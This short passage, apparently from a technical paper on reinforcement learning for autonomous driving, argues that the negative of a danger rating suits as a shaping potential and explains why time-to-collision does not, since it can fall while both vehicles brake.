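The negative of this danger rating would be a reasonable choice for Φ. The framework requires that the rating never rise while both vehicles follow their safe procedures. Without discounting, an agent would therefore never lose shaping reward for emergency braking if the other vehicle brakes too. TTC lacks this property because it can fall while both vehicles are braking if the leader brakes harder than the follower.
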